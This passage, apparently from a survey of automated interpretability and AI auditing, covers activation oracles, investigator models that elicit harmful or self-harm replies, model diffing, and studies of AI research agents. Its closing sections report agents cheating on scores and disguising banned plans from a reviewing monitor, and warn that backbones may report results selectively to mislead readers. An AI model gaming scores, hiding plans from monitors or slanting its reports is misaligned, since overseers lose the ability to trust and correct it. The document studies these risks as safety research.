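The simulator is closer to being narrow than the describer, since it outputs only numbers, but it still has to understand any description it receives. The describer also needs broad knowledge. For example, one neuron was active in passages about "off-policy" methods and "Q-learning", and the describer correctly named reinforcement learning as their common subject, which required knowledge of those terms.

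*NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to describe polysemantic neurons, which a single description fits badly. One agent writes broad descriptions, others split them into separate meanings and group similar ones, and a last agent revises each meaning after seeing measured activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports on models trained to describe features, predict the results of activation patching and identify which input tokens mattered to a decision.

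### Asking questions about activations

The activation oracles that helped on some AuditBench targets read activations directly, unlike a describer, which reads text on which a neuron was active. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built these oracles by fine-tuning a copy of the target model to accept activations along with a written question.

The question contains one placeholder for each activation, such as three placeholders followed by "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's processing, code adds each of the target's activations *vᵢ* to the oracle's own activation *hᵢ* at the matching placeholder:

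*h′ᵢ* = *hᵢ* + ‖*hᵢ*‖ × *vᵢ*/‖*vᵢ*‖

The double bars denote a vector's length. If *hᵢ* has length 5 and *vᵢ* has length 80, the code shrinks *vᵢ* to length 5 before adding it. This lets the oracle accept vectors from different sources without separate adjustments, but the oracle receives only the original activation's direction, not its size.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

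- Questions about a hidden system prompt, such as what tone the prompt told an assistant to use.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- Prediction of up to 20 tokens that came before or after a run of activations. Code can make these examples from any text, with no human labels.

The oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours of GPU time to train, and the one for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on a newer type of GPU. Neither was trained on activations from a fine-tuned target, but most of the tests used such targets.

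| Test | What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word the target hints at but never says | 21% | 4%, best white-box method |
| Secret constraint | An encoded instruction the target follows silently | 59% | 52%, best white-box method |
| PersonaQA, open models | Facts about invented people | About 14% | About 5%, untrained copy of the model |
| Harmful advice | The subject of the fine-tuning | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5, activation differences |

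These results took less setup than the older methods, some of which needed up to four steps. But Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret and kept the one that worked better on separate validation prompts. On one of the three kinds of secret they tested, a black-box method still did better. It had the target complete a user message that began with words like "The secret is".

### How an oracle can state things that are not there

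An oracle can produce a fluent answer even when the activations contain little relevant information. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and were not trained to express uncertainty.

The prediction task may encourage this. One activation rarely determines the next 20 tokens, so training rewards the oracle for writing whatever text is most likely. The oracle also keeps its general knowledge. If asked for an invented person's favourite food, it could answer "pizza" because many people like pizza. That answer would be correct for Maria Silva, a persona in PersonaQA, but it would not show that the oracle had read it from the activations. The untrained model's 5 per cent roughly indicates how often guessing works on this test.

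A true answer can also be misleading. In text inversion, the oracle reconstructs the target's input from the activations and answers from that text. If an auditor asks whether the target believes a user is lying, the oracle might recover the user's message, infer from it that the user is lying, and say yes, even though the target may have formed no such belief. PersonaQA reduces this problem because its prompts contain only a name, so the oracle can't find the answer in the text.

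*Building Better Activation Oracles* identifies faults in the system-prompt questions and the token-prediction task. Its remedies include a better set of conversations, text written by the target model, activations from several layers, and stronger injection of those activations. According to the paper, the largest further gains will probably come from a better task that needs no labels.

Training a natural language autoencoder discourages omissions, because leaving important information out of a description should make the reconstruction of the activation worse. But a false name may worsen the reconstruction only slightly if the rest of the description conveys the right subject. This would fit the errors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found.

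Researchers can also train a model to answer questions about its own behaviour without giving it activations. Karvonen and colleagues used results from CHIVE to train models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the models' own replies. The trained models did better than their untrained versions on new behaviours and on prompts from a different source. Wrong predictions are easy to penalise because code has measured what happened after the edit. Training the models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

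All of these decoders have a narrow role but need broad capabilities. An oracle has to understand free-form questions and describe subjects as different as medical advice and board games. A simple classifier trained on activations can do without this breadth, but it needs labelled examples of each property it is supposed to detect.

### Training a model to find prompts

Reading activations helps only if the target model is processing something relevant. A rare behaviour may never appear in an auditor's tests, so researchers have trained investigator models to write prompts that trigger it.

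Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained such models on randomly chosen behaviours. They compare the method to Bayesian inference. If *y* is the wanted reply and *x* is a prompt, the ideal investigator would choose prompts in proportion to

*p*(*x*) × *p*_target(*y* | *x*).

The first factor favours prompts that look natural, and the second favours prompts that make the target produce the reply. A search normally has to start again for each new *y*, but a trained investigator can propose prompts immediately because it has learned from many earlier behaviours.

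Training began with examples of prompts and replies, then used preferences between better and worse prompts. A final method, based on the Frank–Wolfe optimisation algorithm, ran in rounds to find different strategies, since an investigator might otherwise keep repeating one that worked. The investigators elicited harmful replies for every request in a subset of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and elicited hallucinations 85 per cent of the time.

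Transluce then used reinforcement learning to train investigators that write realistic prompts to elicit behaviours described in ordinary language. The targets included open Llama and Qwen models, according to a summary on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's page about technical employers. The project also introduced the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly a target's replies show the behaviour.

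Such a bound is useful because reinforcement learning needs some success to learn from. If a prompt produces the behaviour once in 1,000 replies, 30 samples will miss it 97 per cent of the time. The investigator then gets no reward, and so no signal that the prompt was slightly better than others.

A standard way to construct such a bound is to take replies from a second source *q* that is more likely to show the behaviour:

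log E_*p*[*r*(*y*)] ≥ E_*q*[log *r*(*y*) + log *p*(*y*) − log *q*(*y*)]

Here *p* is the target's distribution of replies to a prompt, E is an average, and *r* is a judge's score between 0 and 1. Suppose only one reply shows the behaviour, and *q* always produces that reply. Code can calculate how likely the target is to give the reply without waiting for it to appear in a sample. If a new prompt raises the reply's probability from 0.001 to 0.002, the bound doubles, although ordinary sampling would probably still miss the reply. The calculation needs the target's token probabilities, which are available for open models but often not for commercial ones.

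The reward also depends on a reliable judge. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce presents Docent, a tool that turns a loose description of a behaviour into a detailed scoring procedure that human experts can check. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue of strange replies from six open models, shows why such checks are needed. An early judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as self-harm, and automated search tends to exploit such mistakes. People labelled transcripts over several rounds, and a language-model agent revised the judge's instructions until the judge agreed with their labels.

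*WeirdChat* also shows that prompt search with a set procedure can find many patterns of behaviour. Chowdhury and colleagues used two methods, which together found over 1,300 patterns. One evolved prompts towards a chosen behaviour using access to the target model's internals, and the other generated and tested large numbers of prompts. In one pattern, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about sacrificing a passenger on a lifeboat. Some patterns appeared in only 1 per cent of replies.

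Anthropic has tried both training and prompting for a related task, finding categories of queries that make a model violate its intended character. A category might be questions in Chinese about family roles. One method uses reinforcement learning to train a model to propose categories. The other shows a strong general model the highest-scoring queries and prompts it to write new categories. A separate filter lowers the score of queries that openly ask for bad behaviour, so the search favours surprising failures. Both methods beat the baselines, so this step can be done well without training a special proposer.

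Another procedure, *BLOOM-WILT*, raised the average presence of self-harm encouragement in conversations with Qwen3.5-4B from 51 to 100 per cent. It outperformed the other methods that its developers adapted to the same pipeline and amount of computation. This tests how well the procedure can produce examples on demand, not how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

A trained investigator has a narrow role, but it has to write plausible messages about almost any subject. The search around it needs less breadth, because code can generate variations, record scores and keep the best prompts, provided that a model supplies sensible text and a judge can identify which prompts succeed.

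### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has an earlier version of the target can look directly for what changed. Some of this work needs no extra trained model. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* starts with logits, the scores that a language model converts into probabilities for the next token, and exaggerates the effect of training:

amplified = after + *α* × (after − before)

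Suppose training raises the logit of a harmful word, relative to that of a harmless alternative, from −9 to −7. If these are the only two options, the harmful word appears about once in 1,100 samples after training. Amplifying this change with *α* = 3 raises the relative logit to −7 + 3 × 2 = −1, and the word appears about once in four samples. The calculation only amplifies the change, so someone still has to read the resulting text and decide whether the behaviour matters.

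Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applied a similar idea to model activations. They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and subtracted the earlier version's middle-layer activations from the later version's. They then averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions.

To make these averages readable, they used the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt and records which token the model predicts. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the differences while it answered 20 everyday requests. One target had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Its difference vectors decoded to tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about a "cozy cat coffee".

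An agent built on GPT-5 received this evidence, questioned both versions and described the purpose of the fine-tuning. The tests covered 33 targets with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The agent did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat at identifying the general purpose, and over 30 times as well at identifying details. The size of the difference on details suggests that the chat-only agents identified almost none of them.

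As with the AuditBench targets, narrow training probably made these models unusually easy to interpret. All of a target's training examples shared a subject, and Minder and colleagues suspect that the target overfitted to it. When they removed the constant difference from the activations, performance fell on the fine-tuning data and rose on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary data into the training removed most of the trace.

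Karvonen and colleagues put an activation oracle in the same agent and tested it on six targets whose training data was half ordinary chat. Both the oracle and the original readout averaged 2 out of 5. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject, such as risky finance, but did not recognize that anything was wrong with the advice. The original readout needed about 100 trial runs to set the steering strength, while the oracle needed no tuning for the task. Letting the agent continue for several turns did not improve its score.

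### A language-model baseline that only reads replies

An auditor who can reach a model only through an API cannot obtain activation differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' replies. The comparison did not include Minder and colleagues' method, so the results do not show whether reading replies works as well as reading a target's internals.

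In the simpler method, a language model lists differences between two replies to the same prompt. Code groups similar differences, the language model summarises each group, and a majority count determines which target shows the behaviour more. The other method passes all the replies through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one target's replies. A language model then turns those features into readable claims.

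Both methods received replies to 1,000 real user prompts, and a judge tested their claims on 500 new prompts. Kempf and colleagues measured *frequency*, the share of prompts on which the claimed behaviour appeared, and *accuracy*, the share of those cases in which it appeared in the predicted model. Earlier work combined the two into a net difference. A behaviour that appears on 4 per cent of prompts, always in the predicted model, then scores 4 percentage points. So does one that appears on every prompt but in the predicted model only 52 per cent of the time, though the first claim is much more reliable.

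The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in all three experiments. For a model trained on risky financial advice, both found that it gave harmful advice. That claim was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of 500 prompts (3.4 per cent). Only the language-model method detected that training had cut the average reply from 496 tokens to 68. A program would have found this too if someone had thought to have it count tokens.

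Both methods detected more tables in the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The language-model method identified the tables directly, while the autoencoder method identified more of the pipe and hyphen characters that form them. A count confirmed that the share of replies with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 that had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption almost never appeared in its replies. Activation oracles did well on targets of the same kind. Even an oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions identified the assumed gender 91 per cent of the time at its best setting, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. But Karvonen and colleagues already knew that gender was the secret and wrote their questions to find it, while the comparison methods had to discover that the secret was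 about gender.

### What the base model contributes

OpenAI found that stronger models write better neuron descriptions when researchers only prompt them, but Transluce's small describer, fine-tuned from Llama, suggests that fine-tuning can make up for a weaker base model. This result does not show whether a describer needs broad pretraining, because Llama had already learned from a huge range of text.

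The oracle experiments test the effect of breadth, but only in the fine-tuning data. With 400,000 examples in each case, an oracle for Qwen3-8B did better on most measures when 60 per cent of the examples came from the token-prediction task than when all of them came from the system-prompt and classification tasks. Using the full million examples helped further. But oracles trained only on system-prompt questions roughly matched the best older white-box methods on the secrets, and the choice of training data made no clear difference for Claude Haiku 3.5 on PersonaQA. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore be enough for some tasks when the base is a general model.

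An explainer's similarity to its target also seems to matter. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports that a target model explains itself better than another model can, even when the other model is larger or otherwise more capable. A small oracle copied from its target might therefore outperform a much broader one that has to learn how an unfamiliar model represents information.

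Neither Choi and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tried a base model with narrower pretraining. The oracle's million examples contain only about 65 million tokens, so an oracle trained on them from scratch might fail simply because it had not learned enough English. Starting from a narrowly pretrained model would change both how broadly the base was trained and how similar it is to the target, so a fair comparison would include a third oracle of the same size, built on a broadly trained model unrelated to the target.

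## Which parts can be replaced, and whether the rest needs a general model

A general model directs MAIA, the circuit agents and the auditing agents, but code, fixed procedures and specially trained models can already do some of the eight steps of an investigation. The table compares these substitutes. "Tested" means someone swapped in the substitute, kept the rest of the system much the same and got comparable results. "Partly tested" means the substitute covers only some versions of the step, or has worked only in a system that differs in other ways. "Conjectured" means the substitute looks feasible, but there is no direct evidence that it works.

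| Step | What does it now | Best narrow substitute | Evidence for the substitute | How to check the output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing the question | A person, sometimes with a general model that screens replies | Code that ranks components by a statistic | InterpAgent's search found two of four neurons already known to matter | Disable the chosen component and measure the effect | Partly tested |
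| 2. Proposing hypotheses | The backbone | A search through a fixed list of labels | INVERT tied with MAIA on two ImageNet networks | Predict activations on fresh inputs | Partly tested |
| 3. Choosing the experiment | The backbone | The same tests for every target | A one-shot pipeline did about as well as an agent on six circuits | Run different tests and compare the conclusions | Tested on circuits |
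| 4. Producing test inputs | The backbone, a second general model or an image generator | Existing datasets, fixed lists of prompts, scripted edits | The one-shot circuit pipeline took its prompts from a dataset | Confirm that each input contains what it should | Partly tested |
| 5. Measuring | Code for activations, often a judge model for behaviour in text | Code | Standard practice for activations | Repeat the measurement on a component with a known role | Tested for activations |
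| 6. Reading results | The backbone | A threshold, a statistical test or a trained classifier | SAIA improved when a fixed rule decided whether its conclusion had passed | Repeat the test on new samples | Partly tested |
| 7. Checking the explanation | A judge model, a simulator or a person | Code that measures whether a predicted change occurs | CHIVE's prompt edits, the head-swapping score | Submit a false explanation and see whether it fails | Partly tested |
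| 8. Writing the report | The backbone | A template filled in from the experiment log | None | Trace each claim to a logged result | Conjectured |

The evidence that a backbone can be replaced is strongest for the step of choosing experiments, where the substitute is a fixed set of tests. This is surprising because the freedom to choose experiments separates an agent from a pipeline. However, the evidence covers only published circuits, and people who already knew which tests suit attention heads selected the set.

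Code can record an activation, but measuring whether a reply flatters the user usually takes a judge model. An audit that seems to use a general model only for planning may therefore depend on another one for its measurements.

Code may be able to do more of the checking than it does now. Haklay and colleagues tested whether groupings of attention heads that score well on their swap measure also agree with the published groupings. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two measures rank every pair of results in the same order and 0 if they do so for half the pairs. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, τ was 0.74, which means the measures agreed on about 87 per cent of pairs. On three other circuits it ranged from 0.32 to 0.51, but for IOI in Pythia-160M it was 0.03. A program could run the grouping step many times and keep the best-scoring result, but on a new circuit nobody would know in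 advance how far to trust the score.

### Why the weakest step matters

Suppose a travel company's booking assistant recommends more expensive hotels to people travelling to a funeral. An auditing agent's tool may find evidence of this, such as two similar conversations with different recommendations. The agent then has to follow up on the evidence and recognize that the assistant is responding to bereavement rather than, say, urgency.

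Suppose the evidence turns up in 90 of 100 audits and the agent uses it in half of those, or 45. If it reaches the right explanation in 40% of those 45, it gets 18 of the 100 audits right.

| Change to the system | Surfaced | Used | Interpreted correctly | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Perfect surfacing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Correct interpretation doubled | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
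| Evidence always used | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

A perfect tool barely raises the success rate, while doubling how often the agent interprets evidence correctly doubles it. Code that forced the agent to follow up every piece of evidence would also double the success rate, and would be the easiest improvement to make. Interpretation is the weakest step here, but it is probably the hardest to hand to a simple program.

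The multiplication assumes that improving one of the three steps leaves the others unchanged, which may not hold for real tools. If perfect surfacing came with pages of irrelevant output that lowered correct interpretation to 0.3, success would drop to 0.15. The agent in AuditBench had this kind of trouble when summaries from Petri distracted it from its own questions.

One cannot tell from a low success rate which step failed. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated surfacing from the other steps in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each of which tests one to four of ten named fields. For example, a model might say yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

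GPT-5.1 received ten of a target's decisions, with or without the output of a white-box tool, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to new inputs, and code counted how often its answers matched the target's. Gradient-based tools, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each field, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points when the targets gave no explanation or a false one. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

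Zhong and colleagues then analysed the tools' output directly, without GPT-5.1. The gradient scores tracked the fields that determined the decision. The scores from many of the other tools mostly reflected which field was being scored and its value, so those tools seem to have failed to surface the fields that mattered. An automated search that ran 78 further experiments found only modest improvements on the gradient tools.

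They also prove a limit on how much any investigator can gain from a tool:

0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Acc\* is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach. *D* is the set of known decisions, *V* is the target's own explanation, *W* is the tool's output, *X* is a new input and *Y* is the target's decision on it. *I* is the amount of information *W* adds about *Y* when *D*, *V* and *X* are already known. If *I* is 0.005 nats (a unit of information), the tool can raise Acc\* by at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If *I* is zero, even the most capable general model would gain nothing from the tool.

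### Choosing questions and judging results

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested general models on choosing research directions and judging results. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks from AI research broadly, not just interpretability.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six days and $3,000 for model calls to work on the central question of each of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model for tables. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

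The agents did all the engineering, and the authors found that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But both papers got clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had abandoned promising hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the table model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal existed.

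An AI reviewer had pointed out that a seventh statistic might work even though six had failed. Over many rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents received fair criticism, but they mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and did not use it to design a better experiment.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewer recognises good research or just rejects everything. When they repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, most of the failures recurred.

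Opus 4.8 did much better when people had already decided what to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including flattery, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the agent's method achieved:

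closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the original model scores 0.4 and the retrained one 0.7, the share is 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. Shares of 0.8 and 0.05 have an ordinary mean of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.2.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favored the agents, because their entry was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which is the more useful result here.

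The two studies suggest that Opus 4.8 was weaker at judging open-ended results than at having ideas, and that benchmarks removed much of the need for it to judge. But the tasks also differed in other ways. Each attempt in the study by Chen and colleagues took about 30 minutes of training, so the agents could fail many times. People also had to choose the benchmarks carefully, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. For an interpretability agent, the nearest equivalent to a benchmark would be a set of predictions about the target that code can check.

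### The argument for a general model

The case for the general-model requirement rests on four premises:

1. Unfamiliar models call for hypotheses from an open range of concepts.
2. Only broadly trained models can supply those hypotheses.
3. An investigator must choose experiments in the light of earlier results.
4. Only a general reasoner chooses them well.

Premises 1 and 2 support the one-step version of the requirement, that a general model must do at least one of the eight steps. The autonomy version rests mainly on premise 3. The directing version, which puts a general model in charge, also needs premise 4.

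Barez argues in his research agenda that a language-model agent is needed to direct the work. No single method is best for interpreting or correcting a model, he writes, so the agent has to turn an expert's complaint into a hypothesis about the target model's internals and choose the right tools. The agenda describes a future system and does not test this argument.

### Are the possible explanations open-ended?

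Some of the behaviours that CHIVE found have causes that people would be unlikely to list in advance. When a user asked one target model to convert code to MATLAB, it replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The investigator found that the model had a strong tendency to plot sine waves in MATLAB. It also did this with other MATLAB prompts, but never with R or JavaScript. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

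Other investigations have a short list of possible answers. In Pando, a rule uses one to four of ten fields, so there are only 385 possible sets of fields. Zhong and colleagues include a baseline that needs no language model. It samples decision trees that agree with the ten known decisions, then takes a majority vote among them on each new input. Someone has to tell the program that the rule is a decision tree, but an auditor often has similar information in the form of a checklist of known failures.

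A checklist can't include a failure that nobody has seen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents share this limit, since they have nothing to optimise without a benchmark for a new or rare failure. Discovering unknown behaviours therefore requires open-ended hypotheses, but checking a model for known ones does not.

### Where the concepts come from

INVERT gets its concepts from human labels, so it still depends on people for breadth. Written research is another possible source. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from their system, its score on flattery fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, although they ran each version only once. A general model still had to read the literature and decide what was relevant.

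The target can also suggest explanations, which a simple program can collect without understanding them. Zhong and colleagues taught some of their targets to explain their decisions truthfully, and prompting these targets to continue from "yes, because" worked at least as well as any white-box tool. But they taught other targets to give confident explanations that named entirely wrong fields. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a model's account of itself as a hypothesis that needs independent checks.

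A program can find some causes without using concepts, by deleting each phrase of a prompt in turn and measuring how the replies change. A prompt with 40 phrases, tested with 30 replies per deletion, would take 1,200 replies. The program should find that "I'm hooked on being accepted" affects the story, though a person or model would still have to work out that the phrase suggests addiction. It would not find the MATLAB habit, because that required trying R and JavaScript, which were not in the prompt.

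Broad knowledge therefore seems hardest to replace when an explanation has to connect the evidence to something outside it. This doesn't show that the knowledge must be in one large model. A labelled database and a search program might supply enough knowledge for a limited subject, such as medical images, but each new subject would need new labels.

### Do experiments have to follow from earlier results?

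If experiments take little compute, an investigator can run them all in advance. With 20 possible causes, testing each one alone and every pair takes 20 + 190 = 210 experiments. This may be why the fixed tests did well on circuits, where a few standard tools cover most of what researchers want to know about an attention head.

The number of experiments grows quickly if causes combine. Testing every group of three adds 1,140 experiments, which at 30 replies each brings the total to 40,500 replies. An investigator that drops unpromising causes after the first round would need far fewer. Adaptive experiments are therefore most useful when there are many possibilities or each test uses a lot of resources. They also help when the starting evidence is poor, as in MAIA's work on classifiers that relied on backgrounds.

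### Does choosing well take a general reasoner?

An adaptive procedure can be very simple. Suppose one sentence in a prompt of 1,000 sentences causes a behaviour. A program can remove half the sentences, check whether the behaviour remains, and continue with the half that contains the cause. It will find the sentence within ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each test depends on the last result, so the program satisfies the autonomy version of the requirement without a language model.

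If two sentences can each cause the behaviour, removing one will appear to have no effect, and the program's search may report only the other. A person who read both sentences would probably suspect the problem. Programmers could add a step for this case, but they would have to anticipate it and any others.

Choosing between known tools is easier to automate than Barez's agenda implies. His proposed agent would try several editing methods in parallel, run benchmarks to predict their side effects, and keep the method that does the least damage. A short program could do this, but it could not turn a doctor's remark that a patient belongs to an unusual group into a hypothesis about which internal features matter. That part of his design most clearly needs a general model.

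The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied show that general reasoners can also choose badly. Suppose an edit to a prompt raises the rate of some behaviour from 20 to 40 per cent. A standard significance test would detect the change about one time in six with 10 replies before the edit and 10 after, and nearly nine times in ten with 100 of each. A scaffold could calculate the sample size needed and prevent the agent from rejecting a hypothesis until it has collected that many replies.

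Such a rule has to be strict. Kirgis and colleagues required 48 hours of exploration before an agent could start writing, but they let another AI instance waive the requirement if it judged the exploration sufficient. Both agents still settled on an approach too early. Their more serious problem was that they redesigned failed studies poorly, and even a strict rule would not fix that. The general models' poor performance is not evidence that a narrower system would do better.

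### What the comparisons mix together

General models often fill several roles in the same study. In AuditBench, Claude models investigate, write prompts and judge the answers. Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to propose methods, to approve the code and to confirm suspected cheating. Suppose an investigator and a judge each accept a certain kind of bad explanation 20 per cent of the time. Both will accept it 4 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they make the same errors, in which case the study will overstate the system's performance.

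Scoring against measured outcomes reduces this problem. In Pando, a rule succeeds only if it predicts what the target does, however another model rates its wording. Karvonen and colleagues also take their labels from measured changes in behaviour. They used judge models to remove confusing or unreliable cases from the evaluation, but their conclusions stayed the same without those filters.

Tasks with known answers favour both general models and fixed procedures. A general model may remember the answer, as Claude did with the IOI circuit. The designers of a fixed procedure know what kind of answer to expect and can choose its tests and vocabulary to suit. Success on such tasks may not carry over to others. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for making models' explanations more faithful that gained 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but only 2 points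 on more general benchmark questions.

No comparison covered here varies the breadth of a model's training while keeping its size and budget the same. In CHIVE, which comes close to a test of cost, the open model Qwen3.5-397B produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus. But Qwen is also a general model, and a large one, with 397 billion parameters.

Agents with equal budgets can still do different amounts of work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, both Opus agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of it in just over two days. A comparison of breadth would need to hold both the number of experiments and the budget constant.

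### Trusting the backbone

A measuring tool can give a wrong answer, for example when a patching test uses unrepresentative prompts, but a general backbone can also mislead through its choice of which results to report. Barez and colleagues warn that language models may report positive results selectively or shape an explanation to suit what the reader seems to believe. The output can look thorough enough that people stop checking it. In their comparison of research approaches, Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability's robustness to deception as low.

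Agents have already broken rules in research settings. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Averaging repeated scores would remove the reward for this. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the model that reviewed its proposals, which is much harder for a fixed rule to catch. The true rate could be higher, since the count includes only what the monitors detected. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

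Narrow tools can check some of a backbone's claims. To test a claim that removing a feature halves the rate of apologies, code can remove the feature and count apologies with and without it. Code can also compare the report with the experiment log and list every result missing from the report. It cannot list the experiments the backbone should have run but didn't, or decide whether an accurate finding answers the original question. A report of no problems is especially hard to check because it depends on where the agent looked.

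Barez and colleagues propose several further safeguards. Experts could review a random sample, such as 5 per cent, without knowing which explanations the automated checks have flagged. This works well for common errors but less well for rare ones. If 20 of 10,000 explanations contain the same dangerous mistake, a 5 per cent sample has about a 36 per cent chance of missing all of them. Another option is to repeat the analysis with a different backbone and review any disagreements, although models with similar training may make the same mistake. Auditors could also build features designed to mislead the system and test whether they do.

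Replacing the backbone with fixed procedures would remove some of these risks and introduce others. A fixed test has the same blind spots every time, and a target could learn to pass it if that test or a similar one influenced training. A general investigator can vary its approach and follow up on unexpected results. An audit could combine the two by letting the backbone search freely but accepting its conclusions only where separate code has confirmed a prediction.

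CHIVE already makes part of this separation. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of its written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete and do not use them as evaluation labels. A weaker or less reliable backbone model might miss interesting behaviours and test fewer explanations, but the measured effect of an edit would not depend on the model's judgement.
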